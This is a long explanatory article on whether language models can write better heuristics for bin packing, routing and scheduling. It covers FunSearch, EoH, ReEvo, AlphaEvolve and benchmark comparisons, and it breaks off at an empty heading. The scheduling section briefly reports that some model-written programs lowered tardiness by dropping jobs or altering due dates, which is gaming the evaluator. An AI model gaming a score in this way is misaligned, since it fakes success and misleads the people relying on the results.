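# Can large language models reliably write better heuristics for combinatorial problems?

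## What is a heuristic, and how is its quality measured?

In a combinatorial problem, the goal is to find the best arrangement, or any valid one, in a finite but usually enormous set. A heuristic is a procedure that finds a good arrangement quickly without guaranteeing the best one. People use heuristics to load trucks, cut material from stock lengths and assign jobs to machines in a computing cluster. Specialists wrote these procedures by hand for decades. Since 2023 large language models have written them too, and some of their heuristics have beaten well-known human designs on particular benchmarks.

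Much of that work concerns a few old problems. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next item is known. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that starts in one city, visits every other city on a list and returns home. Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson (1954), in *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem*, found the shortest route for 49 American cities. The satisfiability problem is to determine whether the variables in a logical expression can be set to true or false so that the whole expression is true. This closely follows the definition in Cook (2026), *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*.

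### Why not compute the best answer?

Trying every possibility becomes impractical even for small problems. There are (n−1)! possible routes through n cities, where (n−1)! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n−1. The Dutch society for statistics and operations research, VVSOR (2020), calculated that a computer checking a million routes per second would need a little over 24 hours for 15 cities and 8.3 × 10^19 centuries for 33.

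Cleverer methods exist, but there is reason to doubt that any of them is fast on every input, because all three problems are NP-hard (bin packing is NP-hard even when all the items are known from the start). Anyone who had a quick method for every case of one of them could turn it into a quick method for every problem whose answers are quick to check, where "quick" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which has been open since 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). Most researchers think the answer is no. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in that answer at 96 percent in late November.

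Computer scientists had long worked with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability needs time exponential in the number of variables, even when each clause has only three. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted it with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables, and OpenAI announced a similar result at about the same time. This has not yet changed anything in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that its algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer's memory could hold.

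NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs as sizes grow, and it implies very little about any particular input. Exact solvers, programs that return a best solution and a proof that nothing better exists, often do remarkably well in practice. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* gives the shortest walking route over 383 mountain peaks, computed in 0.88 seconds on a desktop computer. The same group's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* also gives a tour with a proof that it is the shortest.

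Results of that size take a lot of computing time, though, and the amount is hard to predict. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, a tour of 49,687 British pubs took 250 years of single-processor time, while a larger tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments took 97. In *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, Vercesi and Buchanan (2026) constructed travelling salesman inputs on which the running time of Concorde, a leading exact solver, grows exponentially.

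When an exact solver can finish in the time available, there is little reason to use anything else. Heuristics are useful when the input is too large for an exact solver, when the answer is needed within milliseconds, or when part of the input has not yet arrived. Exact solvers also use heuristics internally, because finding a good solution early lets them discard branches of the search that cannot lead to a better one.

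### First Fit, Best Fit and Worst Fit

Researchers have argued more about model-written heuristics for online bin packing than for any other problem. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) describes the problem's classic rules. First Fit puts each item into the earliest-opened bin with enough room. Best Fit picks the fullest bin that still has room for the item, and Worst Fit tries the emptiest.

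All three have the same form underneath. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, treat a packing heuristic as a function that takes the new item and the remaining room in every bin and returns a score for each bin; the item then goes to the highest score. This is a priority function. Write s for the size of the item and r for the room left in a bin, and rule out every bin where r is smaller than s. Then:

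- First Fit gives a bin the score −i, where i is its place in the order of opening.
- Best Fit gives it −(r − s), so that the smallest leftover space scores highest.
- Worst Fit gives it r − s, with one exception: an unused bin must score below all the others.

Worst Fit needs the exception because an empty bin is always available and has more room than any bin in use. Without the exception, Worst Fit would open a new bin for every item. First Fit and Best Fit don't need it because they already rank an unused bin last. Best Fit and Worst Fit therefore differ only in a sign and this special case. In the bin-packing experiments, a language model writes and rewrites functions this small.

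Take bins of capacity 150 and four items of sizes 60, 80, 70 and 90, in that order.

| Item | Room in open bins before | Best Fit's choice | Room in open bins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | none open | opens bin 1 | 90 |
| 80 | 90 | bin 1 | 10 |
| 70 | 10 | opens bin 2 | 10, 80 |
| 90 | 10, 80 | opens bin 3 | 10, 80, 60 |

Best Fit uses three bins. The items add up to 300, so any packing needs at least two bins of capacity 150, and two are enough: 60 goes with 90, and 80 with 70. Best Fit therefore uses one bin more than the lower bound of two, an excess of 50 percent. First Fit and Worst Fit pack this list the same way, because no item ever fits in more than one open bin.

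A fifty percent excess is the worst Best Fit can do when two bins would be enough. Mathematicians have proved that First Fit and Best Fit never use more than 1.7 times the smallest possible number of bins, rounded down. Such worst-case guarantees are one way to measure a heuristic, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that heuristics with strong guarantees often perform poorly in practice. For that reason, nearly all the evidence about model-written heuristics comes from running them on many inputs and measuring the results.

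### Scoring a heuristic on many inputs

An instance is one specific case of a problem, such as the list above with its capacity of 150. When items arrive one by one, their order is part of the instance. If the same four items had arrived in the order 60, 90, 80, 70, Best Fit would have filled two bins completely.

The instance distribution is the random process or other source that supplies the instances. Two distributions recur in the bin-packing work. In one, item sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely, and bins hold 150. In the other, sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that here puts most items around 40, and bins hold 100. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose the Weibull case because it resembles many real scheduling workloads.

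The usual score is the optimality gap, which states in percent how much worse a solution is than the best known value, or than a bound that no solution can beat:

$$\text{gap} = 100 \times \frac{\text{bins used} - \text{reference}}{\text{reference}}$$

The measured gap depends on the bound used as the reference. Sim and colleagues use the simple bound from the worked example, total size divided by capacity, which can be too low. Three items of size 80 need three bins of capacity 150 because no two fit together, but the simple bound is 240/150 = 1.6, so even a perfect packing shows a large gap. Romera-Paredes and colleagues use a tighter bound, L2, which accounts for items too big to share a bin. They note that an online heuristic still generally cannot reach this bound, which is calculated from the whole list of items. Part of any online gap therefore comes from not knowing which items will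 arrive later, so the measured gap is best read as an upper limit on how much the heuristic could improve.

Bounds also make it possible to judge a solution to an instance that nobody can solve exactly. The Waterloo group has a tour of 1,331,906,450 stars that is at most 1.0038 times as long as the shortest possible tour, according to the group's page, which a commenter quotes in the forum thread that geeknews opened on the Korean bar tour. That is a gap of at most 0.38 percent, for an instance thousands of times larger than any with a proven optimum.

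A heuristic's gap depends on the instances it is tested on. Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured plain Best Fit at 4.94 to 6.06 percent above the bound on four standard sets with uniformly distributed item sizes, which differ only in the number of items. On Weibull instances with 100,000 items, the same rule was 3.79 percent above the bound.

How scores are combined can also change a ranking. Besides the average excess, Sim and colleagues report wins, the share of instances on which a heuristic uses as few bins as any rival. One heuristic they tested was best or joint best on 81 percent of the instances in one collection, but four others had a better average there.

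A heuristic that someone has adjusted until it does well on a set of instances will look good on that set, so a fairer measure is a held-out test. This is an evaluation on instances that played no part in producing or selecting the heuristic. Romera-Paredes and colleagues developed their uniform-size heuristic on instances they had generated themselves, and only afterwards scored it on public benchmark sets. The public sets had the same range of sizes and the same capacity as the training instances, so this test could expose a heuristic that works only on particular lists, but not one that works only for sizes between 20 and 100.

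### Better than what?

A gap means little without a comparison to the gap of an existing method, called the baseline. Baselines vary widely in strength.

The weakest baseline is a simple rule such as First Fit or Best Fit. These rules are respectable baselines because people use them and they work tolerably on nearly everything without adjustment. But because they are general, they don't exploit what is known about a particular set of problems, such as that every item will be at least 20 units large. A new heuristic developed on such items can, so it may win more because of this extra information than because of a better idea.

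A tuned heuristic is a human-designed rule with a few adjustable numbers set for the distribution being tested. Using one as the baseline removes the advantage a model-written heuristic gets from being fitted to that distribution. Automatic tools can choose the numbers. Sim and colleagues used one such tool, irace, with a budget of 5,000 trial evaluations to retune the constants in model-written heuristics. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) built a tuned baseline, a packing rule with two thresholds. All their experiments, including the tuning, take a few minutes on a laptop. If a model-written heuristic beats Best Fit but only ties with a rule like this, the model has saved someone a little tuning, which is useful but not what most people would call a discovery.

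The hardest comparison is with the best available solver. For the travelling salesman problem, this is an exact program such as Concorde, or the strongest specialised heuristics on instances where exact methods do not finish. The comparison must account for running time, since it is unfair to compare a solver given an hour with a heuristic given a second. Online bin packing has no equivalent solver, because no amount of computing reveals the next item. The hardest comparison there is with a rule designed for the same distribution of items, and the gap to the lower bound shows the most that any rule could still improve.

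Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM-Assisted Combinatorial Optimization*, observe that current approaches rely heavily on expert-designed solvers and manual tuning, and they present language models as a promising way to improve on this. If models could reliably write heuristics that compete with tuned rules and strong solvers, they would save a lot of expert labour. Beating only Best Fit on one kind of list would be a much smaller achievement.

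The four items from the worked example show why these are hard to tell apart. A new rule might open a second bin for the item of size 80 because putting it with the 60 would leave an awkward gap of 10. The 70 then fits exactly beside the 80, and the 90 beside the 60, so the new rule uses two bins where Best Fit uses three. But if the items stop after the 80, Best Fit uses one bin and the new rule uses two. Neither result settles which rule is better at packing bins.

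Testing a heuristic on more instances from a single distribution can show only that it is good on that distribution. Sim and colleagues note that one group of model-written packing heuristics had been tested on 30 instances in total, all from a single Weibull distribution, whereas a recent evaluation of travelling salesman solvers used 1,800 instances from six different families. They call a heuristic that is good on one distribution a specialist, and one that does well across many kinds of instances a generalist. A specialist may be exactly what a company with one steady stream of orders needs. But showing that a heuristic is better for the problem in general takes evidence from other instances and against stronger baselines. Whether language models can reliably write better heuristics depends on how much of that broader evidence there is.

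## How does a language model write and improve a heuristic?

In nearly all of this work, the language model writes a short program, such as a priority function, rather than packing items or planning routes itself. An ordinary computer then runs the program on the problem instances. Running a packing rule takes little compute, so the computer can try thousands of programs and keep the ones that score best. Researchers used this method with machine-generated programs long before language models could write code.

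### Automatic design before language models

A hyper-heuristic is a method that searches for a heuristic instead of searching for a solution. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReEvo*, define the task as finding

$$h^* = \arg\min_{h \in H} F(h)$$

where H is the set of heuristics the method can reach and F(h) is the expected cost of heuristic h, which in practice means its average result on a set of training instances. The older methods differ mainly in H.

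In automatic configuration, H is a single program with different numbers plugged in. The tool irace, which Sim and colleagues used to retune packing rules, works this way. Some hyper-heuristics choose from a fixed set of existing rules. Genetic programming has a much larger H, containing every formula that can be built from a list of primitives such as "item size", "room left", "add" and "divide". It starts with random formulas, scores them, swaps parts between good ones (crossover), makes random changes (mutation), and repeats. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that genetic programming produced packing rules as good as First Fit in 2006 and as good as Best Fit in 2007, and that a version with a memory of earlier items beat Best Fit in 2010.

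The list of primitives is the weak point because someone has to choose it for each problem. Herrmann and Pallez observe that these problems are so complex that the search is usually limited to operations experts defined in advance. A language model does not need this list because it can write any code. It learned from human programs, so its changes tend to resemble ones a programmer might try.

### FunSearch, step by step

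FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2023, keeps the loop of genetic programming and hands crossover and mutation to a language model. The user begins by writing three pieces of code:

- An evaluator runs a candidate on the training instances and returns a score.
- A skeleton does the routine work. For bin packing it goes through the items, calls the priority function for each one and carries out the placement.
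- A starting version of the priority function gives the search somewhere to begin. For bin packing this was Best Fit.

The model changes only the priority function. The fixed skeleton rules out some programs, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that it improves results overall, because the model doesn't waste attempts rewriting, and sometimes breaking, code that already works.

The prompt contains very little English. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of the function, labels the weaker one v0 and the stronger one v1, and adds the first line of a v2. The model then writes the body of v2. Two examples work better than one, presumably because the model can combine them or continue in the direction of the improvement, but more than two help little further. The model was Codey, a code-writing model from Google's PaLM 2 family, with no extra training for these problems. Romera-Paredes and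 colleagues chose a fast model over a better one because the loop needs so many attempts.

Suppose the model returns a v2 that copies Best Fit but subtracts 1,000 from the score of any bin where the item would leave a gap of 1 to 19. This is the rule that saved a bin on the list 60, 80, 70, 90. The evaluator counts two bins for v2 and three for Best Fit, so v2 gets the better score on this list. If v2 also does well on the other training lists, it will appear in later prompts as an example to improve on.

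FunSearch discards a program that crashes, exceeds its time or memory limit (300 seconds and 5 gigabytes for bin packing) or returns an invalid answer. It stores the rest with their scores. To stop the whole search from converging on variants of one mediocre idea, it divides the programs into ten separate populations, called islands. Each prompt uses programs from a single island, and FunSearch adds the resulting programs to that same island. Every four hours it empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

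The whole loop fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
islands = 10 copies of [starting function]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    island = pick an island at random
    v0, v1 = pick 2 programs from it, favouring high scores and short code
    prompt = v0, then v1 (the better one), then an empty v2
    for each of 4 answers from the model:
        run skeleton + answer on every training instance
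        if it ran correctly: store it in the same island with its score
    every 4 hours:
        empty the 5 islands with the weakest best programs
        restart each from the best program of a surviving island
```

"Favouring high scores" has a precise meaning. Within an island, FunSearch groups together programs that get identical scores on every training instance, which are probably the same rule in different words. It then picks group i, with score s_i, with probability

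$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}, \qquad T = 0.1\left(1 - \frac{n \bmod 30{,}000}{30{,}000}\right)$$

where n is the number of programs on the island. Suppose one group scores 0.1 higher than another. At the start T is 0.1, and FunSearch picks the better group about 2.7 times as often. After 27,000 programs T has fallen to 0.01, and the ratio is about 22,000 to one. At 30,000 programs T jumps back to 0.1 and weaker programs get another chance. Each island therefore alternates between exploring widely and refining its best programs.

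For uniformly distributed item sizes, Romera-Paredes and colleagues trained on 20 lists of 120 items, chose among the resulting heuristics by their scores on 20 further lists of 250 items, and then ran the held-out test on the public sets. For Weibull sizes, they trained on five lists of 5,000 items. They also discarded functions that explicitly used the number of bins, because they might not carry over to longer lists.

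FunSearch needed around a million samples for its published results, which it got by running 15 copies of the model and about 140 evaluators in parallel. The usual figure for its cost, 800 to 1,400 dollars per experiment, is Romera-Paredes and colleagues' estimate for a two-million-sample search for admissible sets, not for bin packing. Admissible sets are collections of vectors used to construct cap sets, which are sets of points with no three on a line. The estimate assumes 15 copies of StarCoder, an openly available code model, running for two days on Google Cloud. It covers a single run, and only 4 of 140 runs found the record-breaking cap set in eight dimensions. At 800 dollars each, those 140 runs would have cost 112,000 dollars.

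In the same supplement, Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested what the language model adds by replacing it with random edits built from six arithmetic operations and 14 standard numerical functions. They kept the rest of FunSearch unchanged and ran it on the admissible-set problem. After more than 50 million programs, the random version had stalled well short of the best sets that the language model had found with about two million. They had adjusted the random edits so that these could reproduce the best known programs, and kept finding operations they had left out. Still, the random version did better than they had expected, so some of FunSearch's strength comes from the skeleton and the loop.

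FunSearch needs a quick evaluator, a score that registers small improvements, and a part of the program that a user can isolate, so it doesn't suit every problem. In satisfiability, for example, the number of satisfied clauses can guide the search, but "solved or not solved" can't because it doesn't register partial progress.

### Adding ideas and reflection

A million samples is more than most research groups can afford, and the next systems aimed to use far fewer. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Heuristics*, usually shortened to EoH, have the model describe each heuristic in a few sentences before writing the code. The description, which they call a thought, stays with the code and its score, and later prompts include both. The prompts also give the model specific jobs. There are five of them:

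- E1 asks for a heuristic as different as possible from several existing ones.
- E2 asks the model to find the idea that several heuristics share and to build a new one on it.
- M1 asks for a better version of one heuristic.
- M2 asks for different numbers in the same heuristic, which is close to what automatic configuration does.
- M3 asks the model to find redundant parts and simplify the code.

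(Some later work counts four, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *SimpleEvol*, by leaving out M3.)

The bin-packing run kept a population of 20 heuristics. In each generation, EoH sent each of the five prompts 20 times, evaluated the resulting heuristics, and kept the best 20 of the old and new ones combined. Over 20 generations, this comes to 2,000 requests to GPT-3.5-turbo. EoH picks the heuristic of rank r as a parent with probability proportional to 1/(r + 20), so the best of the 20 is less than twice as likely to be chosen as the worst. The model writes the whole first population, without starting from an expert rule such as Best Fit.

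For the travelling salesman problem, Liu and colleagues had the model write only one function of a larger heuristic. They supplied the rest, a guided local search that improves a route through small changes, such as moving one city to another place in the order, until no small change helps. The model's function then alters the table of distances so that the search can continue. They scored each function by the average gap between the resulting routes and the optimal ones on 64 training instances of 100 random cities each. Concorde, a human-designed solver, computed the optimal routes.

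ReEvo, short for reflective evolution, also dates from 2024 and adds written commentary on the results. The model plays two roles, a generator that writes code and a reflector that writes advice. Each round has five steps:

1. ReEvo picks pairs of working heuristics at random, skipping pairs with equal scores, since the reflector needs a better one and a worse one to compare.
2. The reflector compares the two and writes a short hint about what made the difference.
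3. The generator writes a new heuristic from the pair, their relative performance and the hint.
4. The reflector merges the new hints into a running summary of what has worked so far.
5. The generator uses the summary to write several variants of the best heuristic found so far.

Ye and colleagues liken the hints to a gradient, which gives a numerical optimiser the direction of improvement. Comparing two heuristics can suggest such a direction, which a single heuristic's score does not. In some runs they left the problem's description out of the prompt, so the model had only unlabelled inputs and scores. In one example the reflector still inferred from two heuristics that the goal was to find short routes.

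Ye and colleagues used ReEvo to write components for several kinds of existing algorithm, including guided local search and ant colony optimisation, which builds many random solutions, favouring choices that worked well in earlier ones. A solver often has several such components that depend on one another. *MuEvo* (2026) extends ReEvo's method to evolve these interdependent heuristics together.

### From one function to whole programs

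*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. FunSearch evolves a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. The user puts special comments around the blocks that may change, and everything outside them serves as the skeleton. The model normally returns edits, each with an exact stretch of the current code and its replacement, so it doesn't have to rewrite the whole file to make a small change.

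AlphaEvolve's prompts contain much more information than FunSearch's. They include several earlier programs with their scores, and the user can add equations, written instructions or research papers. AlphaEvolve used two of Google's models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. With stronger models, thousands of samples were enough where FunSearch had used millions, which makes it practical to spend up to 100 hours of computing on evaluating one candidate. The evaluator can save time by testing a new program on easy cases first and continuing only if it does well. AlphaEvolve can also optimize several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues report that this often helps even when the user cares about only one, perhaps because programs that are good in different ways give the model more varied examples.

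This freedom lets a user choose what kind of program to evolve. On many of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that was given the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. The final result often came from a series of different programs, with early ones making large gains on a poor starting construction and later ones refining it. Each program only had to improve the construction it was given, whereas a packing rule that a company will run on next month's orders must also work well on orders it was not evolved on.

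Google's data centres needed a reusable heuristic of that kind to assign incoming jobs to machines. The engineers treated the task as online bin packing with two capacities, processor and memory. The evolved function only ranks machines that the existing scheduler has already found able to run the job, so even a bad function can't produce an invalid assignment. The search started from the function already in use, and a simulator scored each candidate on past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the result on recent workloads not used in the search.

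### Agents and single requests

In all of these systems, a fixed outer program decides what to send to the model and what to do with the answer. A coding agent leaves those decisions to the model, which can read and edit files, compile code, run tests, and use the output to choose its next step. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied four agents in November, including OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, on the travelling salesman problem, a factory scheduling problem called permutation flow shop, and three industrial problems from the ROADEF/EURO competitions. In some tasks the agent received a complete solver to improve, and in others it had to write one from scratch.

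The change in scope matters more than the change in workflow. In EoH or ReEvo, a person identifies which component of a solver limits its performance, and the model rewrites that component. An agent has to identify the problem itself, and may decide that it is a data structure, the way the solver divides its time, or an old constant. Lv and colleagues use the term automatic heuristic design only for rewriting a component inside a fixed framework, and call the broader task automatic algorithm design. SimpleEvol falls between the two. It has a fixed loop but replaces the population with a single line of attempts and a running summary.

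In the simplest arrangement, someone describes the problem in a single request and the model replies with a heuristic, with no outer loop. If the model has a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, it can generate its own instances, time a few drafts and fix bugs before it answers, so some trial and error still happens within the one reply. Unless the request includes instances and a score, the model has to choose its own test, and its heuristic may do well on instances that bear little resemblance to the user's.

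### What people still supply

Each method leaves part of the design to people. The table gives one representative use of each.

| Method | Formulation | Code supplied | Training instances | Score | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, bin packing | Rank the bins for each arriving item | Packing loop, with Best Fit as the start | 20 lists of 120 items, or 5 of 5,000 | Bins used | Optional comments and helper functions |
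| EoH, travelling salesman | Alter the distances when the search gets stuck | Local search, function inputs and outputs | 64 sets of 100 random cities | Gap from Concorde's optimum | Task description and five standing prompts |
| ReEvo, ant colony | Rate each possible choice | The ant colony algorithm, function inputs and outputs | Instances of the smallest size tested | Average solution quality | Task description, optional expert heuristic |
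| AlphaEvolve, data centres | Rank the machines able to run a job | Scheduler and the function already in use | Past workloads | Simulator result | Optional instructions, equations and papers |
| Coding agent | Problem description | A full solver, or none | A training set | An evaluation program | Whatever the user adds |
| Single request | Problem description | Usually none | Often none | Whatever the request specifies | The wording of the request |

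The formulation of the problem limits which heuristics the search can find. FunSearch's packing function receives only the size of the current item and the room left in each bin. It has no tally of the sizes that have arrived so far, the sort of information the 2010 genetic-programming rule could use, so the search could hardly come up with a rule that adapts to a changing stream of items. The people who wrote the skeleton chose these inputs before the model wrote any code.

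The search will exploit any regularity in the training instances and scores, such as the minimum item size of 20 in the uniform lists. Nothing in the loop shows whether that minimum is a lasting feature of the user's problem or an accident of the benchmark. An agent that can edit any part of a solver's code has the same limitation if it works from the same instances and score.

People also intervene between runs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues inspected the first program FunSearch found for admissible sets and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They rewrote the skeleton to consider only sets with this symmetry, which made the search space far smaller. The first program had raised the best known lower bound on a constant called the cap set capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Later runs with the new skeleton raised the bound to 2.2202, which was most of the total improvement.

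## Which human-designed heuristics have model-written ones beaten?

Outside bin packing and satisfiability, model-written heuristics have beaten a function that ran in Google's data centres, textbook rules for ordering jobs, and some of the strongest solvers for planning delivery routes. The margins over strong methods are mostly well under one percent. Larger margins are usually over simple rules or methods that nobody outside Google can examine.

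### Placing jobs in Google's data centres

Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, can leave resources stranded. A machine with no free memory cannot take another job, however many processor cores it has idle. The function that AlphaEvolve evolved to rank the machines for each job is very short. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

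$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

The two fractions add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only when c and m are equal, so the function favours machines where the job would use up the same proportion of each resource. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room, much like Worst Fit.

Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 8 gigabytes. On a machine with 5 cores and 32 gigabytes free, c is 0.8 and m is 0.25, and the score is about −4.56. On a machine with 8 cores and 16 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3, so the second machine ranks higher. Placing the job on the first machine would have left 24 gigabytes of memory free but only one core.

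After the new function beat the existing one in simulation, Google rolled it out to its whole fleet. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers, on average, 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide. By May 2025 the function had been in production for over a year. The published version of AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0, which came out in December 2024, so an older model must have written the function.

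One strength of this evidence is that Google measured the gain in live operation and kept the function running. Outsiders can read the formula and try it on their own clusters, but they cannot check the 0.7 percent gain because Novikov and colleagues published neither the function it replaced nor the workloads. The function was also tailored to Google's machines and jobs, so it might not benefit another company's cluster.

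AlphaEvolve also beat an expert-designed heuristic for splitting large matrix multiplications into blocks that suit Google's chips. Google's engineers collected the matrix shapes that occur in practice, evolved the heuristic on half of them and kept the other half for the test. The new heuristic made this operation 23 percent faster, which cut the training time of Gemini by 1 percent. As with the scheduler, the test used held-out real cases, but only Google can run the baseline.

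### EDD Challenger and MDD Challenger

Scheduling on a single machine is easier to inspect. Each job has a processing time p and a due date d, and the machine does one job at a time. A job's tardiness is how late it finishes, or zero if it is on time. The goal is to find the order with the smallest total tardiness, which is NP-hard.

Two old rules are the starting points. Earliest Due Date, or EDD, does the jobs in order of their due dates. It works well while everything can still be on time, but when the machine falls behind it may spend a long time on a job that is already late while several short ones wait. Modified Due Date, or MDD, dates from 1982 and corrects this. At time t it picks the job with the smallest value of

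$$\max(d,\ t + p)$$

The rule ranks each job by its due date if it can still finish on time, and otherwise by the earliest time it could finish, so among late jobs the shortest goes first.

In *Discovering Heuristics with Large Language Models (LLMs) for Mixed-Integer Programs* (2025), Çetinkaya, Büyüktahtakın and colleagues ran a small version of FunSearch starting from each rule. They used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, with one sampler and one evaluator, and scored each program on 10,000 lists of 25 jobs. Each search took about three days and at most 10,000 attempts, compared with roughly a million attempts for FunSearch's published results. In early trials, some programs reduced tardiness by leaving out jobs or changing the due dates, so the evaluator had to penalise incomplete schedules and lock the data.

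The search that began with MDD produced MDD Challenger. It picks the job with the smallest value of

$$\max(d,\ t + 1.1p)\,(1+\theta) + \frac{p}{t+\bar{p}}, \qquad \theta = \frac{\rho^2}{1+\rho^2}, \qquad \rho = \frac{p}{t + p_{\max}}$$

where the average and the maximum processing time are those of the jobs still waiting. Every change pushes long jobs back a little. Apart from the factor 1.1, the changes fade as t grows, so deep into a long list the rule is nearly the same as MDD.

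Çetinkaya and colleagues illustrate the gain with six jobs that have processing times 10, 11, 10, 10, 11, 10 and due dates 15, 11, 13, 11, 12, 11. MDD's schedule is 144 time units late in total, and MDD Challenger's is 141, which is optimal. But three jobs tie under MDD at the start, and the program takes the first in the list, which is a long one. If MDD breaks the tie in favour of a shorter job, it also reaches 141.

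EDD Challenger is harder to describe, because its published steps do not match its published results. In the pseudocode, the rule sorts the jobs by due date, then swaps two neighbouring jobs if the second is due before the first and some further conditions hold. After the sort, no job is due before the one ahead of it, so the swap never happens and the order is the same as EDD's. But the measured results are very different from EDD's, so the program that Çetinkaya and colleagues tested must do something else.

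They tested both rules on lists of 20 to 500 jobs, without further training. The table gives the average percentage gap from the optimal tardiness. PSK is a more elaborate human-designed heuristic from 1993.

| Jobs | EDD | EDD Challenger | MDD | MDD Challenger | PSK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46.61 | 12.83 | 1.86 | 1.70 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 59.57 | 28.12 | 1.81 | 1.52 | 1.79 |
| 200 | 62.98 | 52.02 | 2.07 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
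| 500 | 127.50 | 271.75 | 48.75 | 48.40 | 48.74 |

EDD Challenger beats EDD on problems with up to 200 jobs but is about twice as bad at 500, although the paper's abstract describes an improvement up to 500. It never comes close to MDD. Even in training, its average tardiness was about 4,680, compared with 4,362 for unmodified MDD. The search that started from EDD, the weaker rule, did not rediscover the idea behind MDD, which dates from 1982.

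MDD Challenger does beat MDD at every size, but by very little. Its advantage is clearest on short lists with many late jobs. In one of the two hardest classes it cut the gap from 6.00 to 2.54 percent with 20 jobs, but only from 5.44 to 5.23 percent with 100, and from 5.47 to 5.38 percent with 500. That fits the formula, whose extra terms matter mainly near the start of a schedule. (The jump to 48 percent in the last row comes largely from lists where the optimal tardiness is close to zero, so that a delay of a few dozen time units counts as a huge percentage.)

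MDD Challenger loses to a stronger human-designed heuristic, a version of MDD to which Bean and Hall added a local search in 1985. Whenever a job is added to the schedule, the search tries moving each scheduled job to the end. This augmented MDD has smaller gaps than MDD Challenger at all four sizes, for example 1.27 against 1.52 percent with 100 jobs, but it is much slower, taking 36 milliseconds against 0.8 with 500 jobs. With the same local search added, MDD Challenger beats augmented MDD, with a gap of 1.08 percent for 100 jobs. The model's formula therefore seems to be a small improvement on the core of MDD, but it does not replace the local search.

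Exact methods are an even tougher test, although two general ones failed as the lists grew. Dynamic programming ran out of memory at 30 jobs, and the commercial solver Gurobi could not handle lists of 100 or more. Branch and Memorize, a specialised exact method from 2021, found optimal schedules in 0.02 seconds for 200 jobs and 1.1 seconds for 500 when Çetinkaya and colleagues ran it. MDD Challenger takes less than a thousandth of a second, so it could be useful inside a program that has to order thousands of lists. For a single list of 500 jobs, Branch and Memorize is the better choice if a second or so is available.

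### Routes built one city at a time

In much of the work on routing, the model writes a constructive rule, which builds a route one city at a time and never revises a choice. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies*, evolved such rules with GPT-5.4 on 50-city instances. During the search, they compared each rule's choices with those of a neural network trained on routing and gave the model the disagreements as feedback. They then tested the rules on larger random instances and on two standard libraries, TSPLIB for the travelling salesman problem and VRPLIB for vehicle routing.

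The best of these rules beat those from EoH and ReEvo by about 2 to 3 percent on TSPLIB. They were not competitive with LKH, the leading travelling salesman heuristic, which repeatedly improves a complete tour by exchanging several of its links at once. Their tours were 14 percent longer than LKH's on 50 cities, 17 percent longer on 200 and 20 percent longer on TSPLIB. On VRPLIB their routes were 14 percent longer. LKH had much more time on the libraries, over an hour against less than eight minutes on TSPLIB. But at 50 cities it needed about one second for the whole comparison, against 0.28 seconds for the rule. The reported averages may also slightly overstate the rules' performance, because Chen and colleagues replaced one of the five travelling salesman programs with a new run after seeing its result.

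*ReVEL* (Van, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results with DeepSeek-V3. Its rules produced tours 9 percent longer than those of OR-Tools, Google's optimisation toolkit, at 50 cities and 11 percent longer at 200. OR-Tools does not always find the shortest tour, so the gaps to the optimum may be a little larger. ReVEL's rules beat EoH's at 200 cities but lost to both EoH's and ReEvo's at 100.

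Constructive rules do better in the job shop, where each job must pass through several machines in its own order. Factories use simple dispatching rules there to decide which waiting operation goes next. Chen and colleagues compared their evolved rules with four classical ones, the best of which weighs how urgent a job is against how much work it has left. The evolved rules finished all the jobs 4 to 7 percent sooner than that rule on random instances, and 5 percent sooner on the 20-job, 20-machine part of Taillard's standard benchmark. They also ran slightly faster. This is a clear win over a fair baseline of the same kind, but the comparison did not include a job-shop solver that keeps improving a complete schedule.

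### Can a model-written heuristic beat a leading routing solver?

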